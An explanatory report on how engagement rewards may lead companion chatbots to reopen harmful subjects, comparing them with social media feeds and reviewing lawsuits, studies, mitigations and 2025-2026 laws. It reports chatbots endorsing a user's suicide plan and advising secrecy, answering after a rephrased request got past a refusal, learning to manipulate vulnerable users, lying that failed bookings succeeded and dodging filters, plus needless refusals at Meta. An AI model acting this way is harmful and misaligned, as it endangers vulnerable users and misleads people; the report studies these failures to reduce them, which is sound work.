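| Safeguards fail | It refuses or refers at first, then answers similar requests later |
| Training rewards engagement | It reopens the subject more than an otherwise identical model trained without the reward |

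Users raised the subject of suicide in most of these cases. Adam also came back to ChatGPT to talk after suicide attempts, so he sometimes returned to the subject himself. This does not excuse a reply that endorses a plan or advises secrecy.

Personas explain some of the Character.AI conversations well. The pro-anorexia chatbot behaved as its label suggested, and Dany spoke as a character in a doomed romance might. The USC audit slightly supports this explanation, since replies to the same kind of message varied more between conversations on Character.AI than on the other two platforms. But ChatGPT was not playing a character in most of its exchanges with Adam.

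Agreeableness fits Adam's conversations better. ChatGPT repeatedly told him that his feelings and plans made sense, and it let him set the direction. Agreeableness might even explain the insults in the Kentucky filing, since a chatbot that calls a user ugly may be agreeing with what they have just said about themselves.

If the quoted messages are accurate, safeguards also failed. ChatGPT at first resisted one of Adam's requests and gave him crisis resources, then answered after he offered a different reason for asking. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety training can weaken in long conversations. A failed safeguard explains why a harmful reply reached the user, but not why the model generated it.

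Garcia's allegation that the character kept bringing up suicide best fits what an engagement reward would produce. But a persona or the influence of earlier messages in the context could produce the same behaviour, and Character.AI has not disclosed what it rewarded its models for. In the Raine case, agreeableness and weak safeguards can explain nearly all the quoted exchanges. An engagement reward may still have contributed indirectly, by making the model more agreeable or more likely to end its replies with an offer.

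OpenAI could test this by replaying Adam's side of the conversations to two versions of the same model, one trained with a reward based on users' reactions and one without. It could then compare how often each version mentioned suicide when Adam's latest messages had been about something else. This could show whether the reward changed what ChatGPT wrote to him, but not how he would have answered different replies.

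## How chatbots compare with social media feeds

Researchers and courts have examined social media feeds for much longer than chatbots, and much of the concern about engagement rewards began with feeds. Both products learn from what users do. But a feed selects posts that other people made, while a chatbot writes its own messages to one person, so evidence about feeds only partly applies to chatbots.

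### How a feed ranks posts

Engagement-based ranking orders posts or videos by how likely a user is to react to them or keep watching. For each candidate post, a model predicts what this particular user would do, and the software combines the predictions into a score. A simple version looks like this:

score = *a* × P(like) + *b* × P(comment) + *c* × expected seconds watched

P(like) is the predicted probability that the user likes the post, and the company sets the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. Real formulas have more terms. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). In the code Twitter published that spring, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like,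 and a predicted complaint to moderators greatly lowered the score.

Suppose Maya, who is 15, joins a video app that assigns a weight of 1 to a like, 5 to a comment and 0.1 to each second watched. All the numbers are invented.

| Video | P(like) | P(comment) | Expected seconds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clip | 10% | 2% | 12 | 1.40 |
| Dieting video, on her first day | 2% | 1% | 10 | 1.07 |
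| Dieting video, after she has lingered on several | 2% | 1% | 25 | 2.57 |

At first the comedy clip ranks higher. The app still shows Maya a few dieting videos, because it has to test different subjects to predict what she will watch. She watches them to the end because they make her anxious about her body, but she doesn't like them or comment on them. The app counts time spent watching anxiously the same as time spent watching with pleasure, so it now predicts that she will watch such videos for 25 seconds and ranks them above the comedy. She sees more of them and lingers on some, and each one she finishes confirms the prediction. The app also shows her less comedy, so it has fewer chances to detect that she would enjoy it.

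### The same loop in a chatbot

If Maya told a companion chatbot that she hated her body, her reaction to its reply could also be used in training. The stages differ in ways that affect how quickly harm could build up and who would notice it.

| Stage | Feed | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What the system chooses | Existing posts, from a large pool | The wording of a new reply |
| Which signal comes back | Viewing time, likes, comments, shares, skips | Whether the user writes again, retries or ratings, and the user's own words |
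| How fast it adapts | Often within minutes, for this user | At the next message through the context; over weeks or months through training |
| Who can see it | Other people can see the posts, but usually only the user and the company see the whole sequence | Usually only the user and the company |

Feeds adapt to engagement faster than chatbots do. In a feed, a person's engagement directly changes what they see next. A chatbot also responds at once to what Maya writes, because her message is in its context, but rewarding it for her engagement has an effect only when the company trains the next version, and that change then applies to every user. The replies Maya gets from a chatbot trained in this way therefore reflect what kept earlier users writing.

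Memory can narrow this gap. A reward model given notes about each user can score the same reply differently for different people. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned from such notes to encourage only the vulnerable users.

### What Facebook's weights did

Facebook's ranking change of January 2018 is the best-known example of a company changing the weights. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen ties between friends and improve people's well-being. The Wall Street Journal described the new scoring in September 2021, using internal documents it had obtained. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a substantial comment was worth 30. Scores were adjusted for how close the two people interacting were.

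Comments are an imperfect measure of meaningful conversation between friends, because people also comment when they are furious. The Journal reported that Facebook's own researchers found misinformation, toxicity and violent content to be unusually common among reshared posts. It also reported that some political parties in Europe had told the company they had shifted towards negative posts because these now spread further. A feed's incentives can therefore change what people write as well as what the software selects.

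The angry-face reaction provides clearer evidence about a single weight. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had counted it as five likes from 2017, then reduced its weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. According to internal documents, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content but were just as active. Chatbot companies may also be able to remove a signal that favours harmful content without losing measurable engagement, since a label such as "the user replied" also rewards replies to provocation. However, the documents were made public by a whistleblower, Frances Haugen, and outsiders have not been able to check the underlying tests.

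### Feeds and posts about self-harm

The inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died in 2017, examined her social media feeds in unusual detail. In her last six months, she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 items on Instagram, including some 2,100 related to depression, self-harm or suicide. Pinterest also emailed her suggestions for more images about depression, which is similar to a chatbot messaging a user first.

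In September 2022, coroner Andrew Walker concluded that Molly Russell died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". He found that the platforms' algorithms had sometimes produced binges of such content, including items she had not asked for, and that it had probably contributed to her death in more than a minimal way. An inquest does not decide civil or criminal liability, and Walker could not test what would have happened if she had seen a different feed. But he had the posts and evidence from the companies, so his conclusion rests on a fuller record than the chatbot complaints do.

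About one in eight of the items Molly saved, liked or shared concerned these subjects. Her activity reflected her distress and was also input to the algorithm, so the count cannot show how much of this material she sought out and how much the platform supplied.

Test accounts can separate the algorithm's effect from the user's choices, because the researcher controls what the account does. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal set up more than 100 automated TikTok accounts that signalled interest only by how long they lingered on a video. One was programmed to linger on sad videos, and within about 40 minutes, 93% of what TikTok showed it concerned sadness or depression. TikTok objected that people have more varied interests than a bot, which is a serious limitation of the test. A program that lingers on every sad video and nothing else gives the algorithm a much stronger signal to show sad videos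 than most teenagers would.

For *Deadly by Design* (2022), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate used accounts registered to 13-year-olds, pausing on and liking videos about body image and mental health during each account's first half-hour. One account received suicide content in under three minutes. Accounts whose usernames referred to losing weight received twelve times as many videos about suicide and self-harm as the others. The group counted recovery videos as harmful, so its totals overstate the number of harmful videos. Amnesty International's *Driven into Darkness* (2023) ran automated accounts for longer. After five or six hours, nearly half the videos shown to accounts that had signalled an interest in mental health were potentially harmful, about ten times the volume shown to accounts without that interest.

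Real users' feeds show a similar pattern. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths et al., 2024) analysed more than a million videos TikTok had delivered to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. Those with eating disorders received over four times as many dieting videos and more than forty times as many videos promoting eating disorders, though the second ratio is so large partly because the other group saw almost none. An internal Meta study, which Reuters described in October 2025, found that posts close to eating-disorder content made up 10.5% of what Instagram showed teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using it, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Meta's researchers noted that they could not establish cause. Unhappy teenagers may look for such posts, the posts may make them unhappy, or both.

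Together, these studies make it very likely that when a user shows interest in self-harm or dieting, feeds show them more content about it. No comparable evidence exists that engagement training makes chatbots return to those subjects. One reason is that chatbots are harder to test this way. A researcher can open a new TikTok account and count the videos that appear, but a chatbot's replies also depend on the tester's exact wording.

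### What people react to and what they want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's engagement-based algorithm gave people what they wanted, in a study of 806 American users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and rated the emotions in each tweet, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

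The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary), and more sadness and anxiety, by a little over 0.2 each. The political tweets it selected were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and they left readers feeling worse about their opponents. Users did not prefer these political tweets, so engagement did not match stated preference for the material that provoked the strongest reactions.

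The algorithm made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected the increase in happiness, but they had also expected the negative emotions to decrease, because a company that tests for retention should favour pleasant feelings. The result suggests that a product can upset people and still keep them as users.

The study accounted for whom each person followed, which made it stronger than a simple comparison of popular and unpopular tweets. But it did not assign anyone to a feed, so it measured reactions to single tweets rather than the effect of using an algorithmic feed for months. It also concerned politics, so it is weak evidence about content on suicide or disordered eating.

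When Milli and colleagues rebuilt the timeline from the tweets users said they valued, it contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with users' existing views. Relying on stated preferences could cause a related problem in chatbots, because someone with an eating disorder may sincerely say they want a chatbot to keep encouraging them to lose weight.

### Could a system change what people like?

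So far, the feed has only followed Maya's interests. A system trained to maximise engagement over a long period could also gain by changing them. If *u* stands for a user's tastes and *x* for the post shown, the system's total reward is:

total engagement = *r*(*u*₁, *x*₁) + *r*(*u*₂, *x*₂) + *r*(*u*₃, *x*₃) + …

Here *r* is the engagement at each step, and the user's tastes depend partly on what the system has already shown them. An early post can therefore be worth showing even if it gets little engagement itself, as long as it makes the user easier to keep engaged later.

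Suppose a user watches varied videos for 30 seconds each and dieting videos for 20, but after ten dieting videos becomes more interested and watches each further one for 45. Over 100 videos, a varied feed produces 3,000 seconds of viewing, and a feed of only dieting videos produces 10 × 20 + 90 × 45 = 4,250. A system that maximises viewing time for the next video alone would keep showing varied videos, while one that maximises the total would choose the dieting feed.

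*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) simulated political news recommendations, some of which polarised the user. In the simulation, a reinforcement learning system learned to polarise users early and then serve them content that suited their new views. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to predict such shifts in preference from past data before releasing a recommender. The method compares the shifts with those under a policy considered safe, such as random recommendations, and penalises the recommender for the difference. In simulations, this reduced manipulation while keeping much of the engagement.

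In both studies, the researchers decided how posts would change people's tastes, so the results show that a system can learn to exploit such changes, but not that commercial feeds do. The theory is an even worse fit for the chatbot training that companies have disclosed. Meta's reinforcement learning scores one reply at a time, like the system that looks one video ahead. Williams and colleagues also saw no significant increase in harm when they trained over more steps.

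A company could still produce the same effect without training a system to plan. Suppose it builds twenty versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the best day-30 retention. If one version happens to make users more dependent on it, the company may end up choosing that version because of its effect over a month, even though no version was trained to plan that far ahead.

### Small effects on average

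Several large studies have found that social media has little or no effect on the average user. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, and causation could run in either direction.

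Experiments on adults also point to small effects. Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 American election. Their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations without Facebook and 0.04 without Instagram. In an exploratory analysis, the Instagram improvement seemed to come from women under 25, which would fit a harm concentrated in one group.

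In the most relevant experiment on ranking, Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, moved thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the apps, which shows that the algorithm increased engagement, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change detectably. Facebook users also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, so removing the algorithm did not improve the feed in every way. Milli and colleagues cite studies of YouTube in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and outside links rather than recommendations.

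These results are good evidence against the claim that feeds seriously harm most people, but weaker evidence about harm to a small group. If an app lowered the well-being of 2% of its users by a full standard deviation and did not affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. An experiment with 10,000 people in each group has a margin of error of nearly 0.03, so it could easily miss the difference. That an average cannot rule out such a group does not show that one exists. Showing that requires evidence about vulnerable users, like the TikTok study of people with eating disorders.

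### Where the comparison holds

Chatbot and feed companies both use behaviour as a stand-in for satisfaction, and both rely on A/B tests that can approve a harmful change because engagement rises. The choice of measure matters for both. Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told* reports that in August 2026 Instagram's top data scientist told a Tennessee jury that the company wanted teenagers to have more "sessions", not more time in the app, but admitted that time spent had also been rising. Chai similarly distinguished return visits from long conversations in its tests.

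The evidence on feeds also makes it more plausible that harm from chatbots falls on a minority of users and doesn't show up in averages. A feed can identify these users from how they watch, as it did with the accounts that lingered on sad videos. A chatbot often doesn't need to infer this from behaviour, because users tell it what is wrong.

### Where the comparison fails

A feed can show posts about self-harm only if somebody has posted them, and once moderators remove a harmful video, nobody will see it again unless someone reposts it. A chatbot does not depend on existing posts. It writes a new reply for each person, so there is no single item to remove. However, its developer can alter millions of future replies in a day by retraining the model or changing its instructions, whereas Instagram cannot rewrite what its users post.

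Lingering is also a vague signal, because Instagram can only infer why Maya stopped scrolling. She may have told a chatbot the reason in plain words, which makes a harmful reply harder to excuse as a prediction error. The same private conversation also lets the chatbot respond to her situation, by asking whether she is safe or helping her work out what to tell her mother. A feed can put a helpline number above a search result, but it cannot ask what is stopping her from calling.

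Chatbot conversations are more private than social media feeds, which makes harm harder to notice. Other people can see and report the posts in a feed, and a friend may notice what somebody likes. Nobody else normally reads a user's chats with a companion chatbot, so a harmful conversation can continue for months.

A social network pays very little to show one more video, which somebody else made and which may carry an advertisement, while a chatbot company has to pay for every reply. Endless use is therefore a more natural goal for a social network than for a chatbot company.

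Because of these differences, evidence about TikTok should make us more suspicious of chatbots trained on engagement, but it is not conclusive. Although both systems turn user behaviour into a reward in much the same way, a feed only needs to select another dieting video, while a chatbot must first learn that raising the subject keeps people writing.

### The social media trials of 2026

American courts began testing in 2026 whether the design of a social media platform can itself cause harm. By August, individuals had brought most of more than 3,300 lawsuits combined in Los Angeles, and over 1,000 school districts had sued separately, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What’s the latest in the trials over claims social media is hurting* (2026). The main cases had reached these outcomes by early November:

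| Case | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Young woman v. Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury found negligence in March and awarded $6 million | Both companies have appealed |
| New Mexico v. Meta | Jury ordered $375 million in March; judge added $567 million and design changes in August | Meta said it would appeal |
| Kentucky school district v. four companies | $27 million in settlements before a June trial | Settled |
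| Tennessee v. Meta | Settlement in August | Settled |
| Four states v. Meta, Oakland | Settlement with 52 attorneys general in August, worth up to $17.1 billion | Announced subject to court approval |
| Two teenagers v. Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, Los Angeles | Last settlement on 2 November | No verdict |

The first Los Angeles case is the most relevant to design. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as Kaley, said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. American law shields internet companies from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which they argued led to longer and less intentional use. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*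 (2026). In June, the judge refused both companies a new trial.

A New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. In the second phase of the case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). He ordered warnings, a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, and restrictions on AI chatbots. The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for Meta. The limit averages three hours a day, so it would affect only very heavy users.

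Meta settled less than ten days into the Oakland trial. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that $12 billion of the settlement is guaranteed, while most of the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. Meta must let teenagers switch to a non-personalised chronological feed, limit their access and notifications at night, and hide like counts by default. Under-18s will also have a default limit of two hours a day, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). The agreement does not restrict infinite scroll, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

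An option to turn off engagement-based ranking protects teenagers less than a safer default would, because they have to choose it and the algorithm is built to hold their attention. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's internal data and could use it to answer some of the questions that can't be answered with test accounts. But Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

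The two teenagers' case would have been more relevant to harmful topics. One of them, K.D.B., said that Instagram and Facebook had caused disordered eating and other mental health problems, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Meta settled with her two days after jury selection began. Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled the following Monday, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*.

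The Los Angeles verdict supports the idea that design can cause harm independently of any particular post. But it is one jury's judgment about one person, it was decided on the civil standard of "more likely than not", and an appeals court may overturn it. The settlements are weaker evidence, since a company may pay to avoid the risk of a larger loss. A Meta safety executive told the Tennessee jury that she could not rule out addiction to Instagram but knew of no evidence of anything beyond "problematic use" (Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*). None of these cases produced a finding that engagement-based ranking drew a user back to suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.

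Lawyers are already applying the same approach to chatbots. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI alone by June. Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot than in a feed. Autoplay works the same way whatever the next video contains, so a jury can judge it without judging the video. When a chatbot ends a conversation about not eating with an offer to talk more about food, the offer both prolongs the conversation and is itself the harmful content. A plaintiff can point to those words, but would still need the company's training records to show that an engagement reward produced them.

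## Changes to training, products and law

A company can stop engagement rewards from leading to harmful replies by changing the reward, the training method or the surrounding product. Researchers have tested some of the training changes. Companies have introduced most of the product limits without publishing results, and lawmakers have mostly regulated the product.

### Rewarding something other than a reply

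In the BlenderBot experiment, rewarding joy in users' replies, rather than any reply, halved the share of controversial responses from the chatbot. But this reward could also teach a chatbot to avoid sad subjects, since a kind response that moves someone to tears would score badly.

Scoring the change in a user's mood over the conversation would be fairer, because it would reward the chatbot for comforting them. But a person in despair may sound relieved when a chatbot agrees that nothing can be done, so the developer would still have to check what the chatbot had agreed with.

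Longer-term well-being is a better goal, but a poor training label. Meta's team found retention hard to predict from a single reply, and well-being is probably harder. It could work better as a final check. The company would survey both groups in an A/B test some weeks later, and would not release a version that left people worse off. A common rule of thumb for the size of such a survey is:

answers needed per group ≈ 16 / *d*²

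Here *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, each group needs 6,400 answers, which a large app could easily collect.

Users at risk are much harder to survey in such numbers. If one user in 100 has recently mentioned self-harm and one in 20 answers surveys, each group would need 12.8 million users to get 6,400 answers from those at risk. Two such groups would exceed Character.AI's monthly audience. Detecting a larger difference of 0.2 would take only 800,000 users per group. A big company could therefore detect serious harm to users at risk, though the people doing worst are probably the least likely to answer.

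### Keeping user signals out of reinforcement learning

Meta used predictions of user behaviour to select training examples but not as a reward in reinforcement learning. This limits how far training can amplify a harmful pattern in the logs.

Williams and colleagues give a reason to expect some benefit. Users reveal a lot about themselves, so a model trained on their reactions can learn which tricks work on each kind of person. A model trained on the judgments of paid annotators usually has no information about them, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But Meta's engineers report no comparison of the same chatbot trained with and without user signals in reinforcement learning, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

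A company can also reintroduce engagement as a criterion through the final A/B test, as OpenAI did when it approved the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. After withdrawing that update, OpenAI said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if A/B tests looked good. This works only if the company tests for those problems.

Meta already has a method that could be adapted to check whether training rewards returns to harmful topics. Nie and colleagues compare how often features such as emojis and stock phrases appear in the replies their reward models accept and in those they reject. A developer could do the same for replies that bring up self-harm again after the user has moved on. If these made up 3% of accepted replies but only 1% of rejected ones, the reward model would probably be favouring them, and the developer could fix it before training the chatbot.

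### Penalising and filtering harmful replies

A developer can keep the engagement reward and subtract a penalty for harm:

score = chance that the user writes again − λ × chance that a classifier flags the reply

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. In this invented example, λ is 1:

| Reply to a distressed user | User writes again | Classifier flags it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests outside help | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
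| Openly dwells on suicide | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Hints at the same despair | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

The penalty rules out the open reply, but the hint now scores higher than the suggestion of outside help. Doubling λ would reduce the hint's score to 0.55 and give the suggestion of outside help the highest score. It would also lower the score of any good reply that the classifier flags by mistake, such as a direct question about whether the user is safe.

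Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to prevent the harm in their own experiments. They first mixed examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. Harmful behaviour in the therapy-talk setting fell very little, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. But the chatbots scored better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a company that relied on those tests would have wrongly concluded that the safety data had worked.

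The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to screen conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter:

- one with a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour;
- one with a set of written principles;
- one that rated harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2;
- one that kept the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do.

Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the four was clearly best.

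In one setting, filtering replaced one kind of manipulation with another. When a user asked for a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When training included a filter, the chatbot instead learned to talk the user out of booking, for instance by casting doubt on the weather at the destination. The filter model had access to the failed booking, and its instructions mentioned hidden errors, but it missed this subtler behaviour.

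Filtering also had limits in therapy-talk, where harmful replies were easier to recognise. The filter removed a large share of the conversations, and those that remained were much less harmful than the chatbot's average output. But the chatbot still learned to produce harmful replies from the borderline cases among them.

A companion chatbot trained with such a filter might never mention suicide but keep asking whether the user still feels as empty as last week. This is an inference from an experiment with a small model and simulated users, and today's models would probably make better filters. The researchers recommend inspecting a trained chatbot's replies to the kinds of conversation used in training, but usually only the developer can do this.

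### What OpenAI and Anthropic have changed

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, bars models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. A section added in October 2025 tells models to support users' ties with other people and avoid fostering isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should not actively optimise for engagement or reliance, and should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is.

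Both companies use these documents in training, so the clauses matter more than a general statement of company values. But models do not always follow them. Both companies' models failed some checks in the *EUDAIMONIA* tests, which cover engagement hooks and other behaviours. The documents also don't stop a company from choosing between finished versions of a model based on how often users return.

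In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians. In its automated test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91%. In a similar test on emotional reliance, they rose from 50% to 97%. These gains are large. The test cases were deliberately hard, so the results do not mean that 9% of real conversations about suicide go wrong. OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test, and the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only about three-quarters of the time. The published results do not include how often ChatGPT returned to a subject the user had left.

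### Goodbyes and breaks

Companies would probably lose little by letting people leave, because appeals to stay seem to add few messages to the average conversation. A developer could instruct the chatbot to answer a goodbye with a plain farewell unless the user seems to be in danger. The chatbot could still try to keep the user talking one message before the goodbye, so the developer would need to test more than farewells. No published trial seems to have tested whether plain farewells leave people better off.

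ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions since August 2025, but OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people take them. Some laws now require a reminder every three hours. The average active user of Character.AI spent about two hours a day on it, which is too little to trigger that reminder.

The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that reminding users that the chatbot is not human could deepen the distress of isolated people, who usually know this already. Their concern is reasonable, but it is better supported for repeated reminders of this kind than for a suggestion to take a break.

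### Memory, notifications and human help

Keeping crisis disclosures out of ordinary memory would stop a note about self-harm from resurfacing in an unrelated chat. A company could keep a separate, short-lived record for safety checks, similar to OpenAI's safety summaries. It could also bar messages the chatbot sends unprompted from mentioning a crisis unless the user has asked for a check-in.

Deleting every sensitive note about users may not stop a chatbot from targeting vulnerable people if its training still rewards harmful behaviour. In one follow-up experiment by Williams and colleagues, the only cue to whether a simulated user would reward harmful encouragement was a favourite colour in the stored notes. The chatbot learned to give that encouragement to users who liked red. In another, vulnerable and other users began with identical messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only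 by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

When a user is in danger, the safest way for a chatbot to change the subject may be to hand the conversation over to a person. Most chatbots only recommend a crisis line. In September 2025, OpenAI went further by offering to alert parents when a teenager whose account is linked to theirs seems to be in acute distress.

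False alarms are a serious problem because crises are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose the same share of a million teenagers had such conversations, and a detector flagged 90% of that group but also 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 teenagers correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so about 88% of its alerts would be mistaken. Human review could remove many of these, though it would take time and expose private chats to staff. An alert could also endanger a child whose distress comes from abuse at home, and teenagers who expect an alert may stop confiding in the chatbot.

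### Age limits

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. Minors could still use other features, such as making stories with characters. If the company identifies minors correctly, the ban prevents them from having harmful open-ended chats on its app, however those chats might start.

Teenagers can lie about their age or move to an app with weaker safeguards. Character.AI does not seem to have published data on how many did either, or on how they felt afterwards. An age limit also does not protect vulnerable adults, who can still use the same characters and models trained the same way.

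### When safeguards leave people alone

A company can reduce harmful replies by refusing to discuss suicide, but an abrupt refusal may come just when someone has found the courage to mention it. Caution can also easily spread to harmless requests, as it did at Meta. Nie and colleagues report that needless refusals peaked at over 30% of replies in internal tests of the fifth and sixth versions, then settled at around 20%. On prompts from users, they fell from over 20% to under 5%. These figures cover all subjects, so the rate for people in distress could be higher or lower.

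Removing a familiar companion can hurt people too. When Replika suddenly restricted erotic role-play in February 2023, some users described grief, and moderators of a Replika forum posted suicide prevention resources. For someone who relies on a character every night, a gradual reduction with a clear explanation and another source of support is probably safer than locking the account.

Tests of a safeguard therefore need to measure whether the chatbot abandons users as well as whether it produces harmful content. A chatbot that answered every disclosure with a hotline number and then stopped responding would pass a test for harmful content alone, even though it abandoned every user who disclosed something.

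### California's lost engagement clause

California's SB 243 began as an attempt to regulate engagement. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the March 2025 version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals or "from encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". It would also have required operators to undergo outside audits and report each year how many times a chatbot had brought up suicidal thoughts or actions with a user.

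In July, the bill still required reasonable steps against engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally (California Legislature, *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)*, 2025). Amendments in the state Assembly then "significantly narrow[ed]" the bill and removed the audits (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 243*, 2025). The final law has no engagement clause. Tech Policy Press reports that prominent child safety groups, including Common Sense Media, withdrew their support after lawmakers weakened the bill. Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, called the result "basically a Nothing Burger", while OpenAI praised its "clear guardrails" (Newsday).

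The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users who express such thoughts to crisis services. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law does not mention eating disorders.

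From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued, but not how often their chatbots raised the subject of suicide. The deleted requirement to report that second figure would have given the public its first regular data on something close to returns to a harmful topic. Operators must also describe their protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". A literal reading of this wording could encourage cautious companies to end conversations that should continue.

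The original engagement clause could have limited how companies train chatbots, since a company that rewards a chatbot for getting replies would struggle to show that it was taking reasonable steps to avoid encouraging them. But the clause was very broad, and it made no exception for safety questions such as "Are you safe tonight?", which also encourage a response.

Another bill, AB 1064, addressed engagement-maximising design more directly. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or disordered eating, or optimise engagement in a way that overrode its safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it was "imperative that adolescents learn how to safely interact with AI systems" (Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*).

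In September 2026, Newsom signed a stronger law on children's use of chatbots, SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It imposes time limits for minors, requires safety plans, and makes operators alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). OpenAI supported the law. The wider package includes independent child safety audits (TechSpot, *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16*, 2026), a version of an idea dropped from SB 243. None of the provisions Lecher describes limits what a company may reward in training.

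### Other states and the European Union

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Rules most relevant to engagement |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Crisis referrals; reminders every three hours that the chatbot is not human |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Crisis referrals; break reminders for known minors |
| California SB 1119 | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 under the state's default rule | Time limits for minors; alerts to parents |
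| Washington HB 2225 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Measures against manipulative engagement techniques with minors |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Companion rules apply from January 2027 | Monitoring for suicidal thoughts and self-harm; limits on companions for minors |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since February 2025 | Ban on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm |

New York law defines an AI companion partly as a system that asks users unprompted questions about their emotions. The definition therefore covers chatbots that reopen painful subjects, but the law does not restrict these questions.

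Washington's law goes further in regulating how a chatbot behaves. When the user is a minor, operators must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from acting lonely or abandoned when the user wants to leave, or from prompting the user to return for emotional support. These tactics closely match the evidence on how chatbots respond to goodbyes. But the law regulates the chatbot's messages, not the reward used to train it, so a company could still train for engagement and filter out the listed tactics. The filtering experiments suggest that subtler tactics might then replace them.

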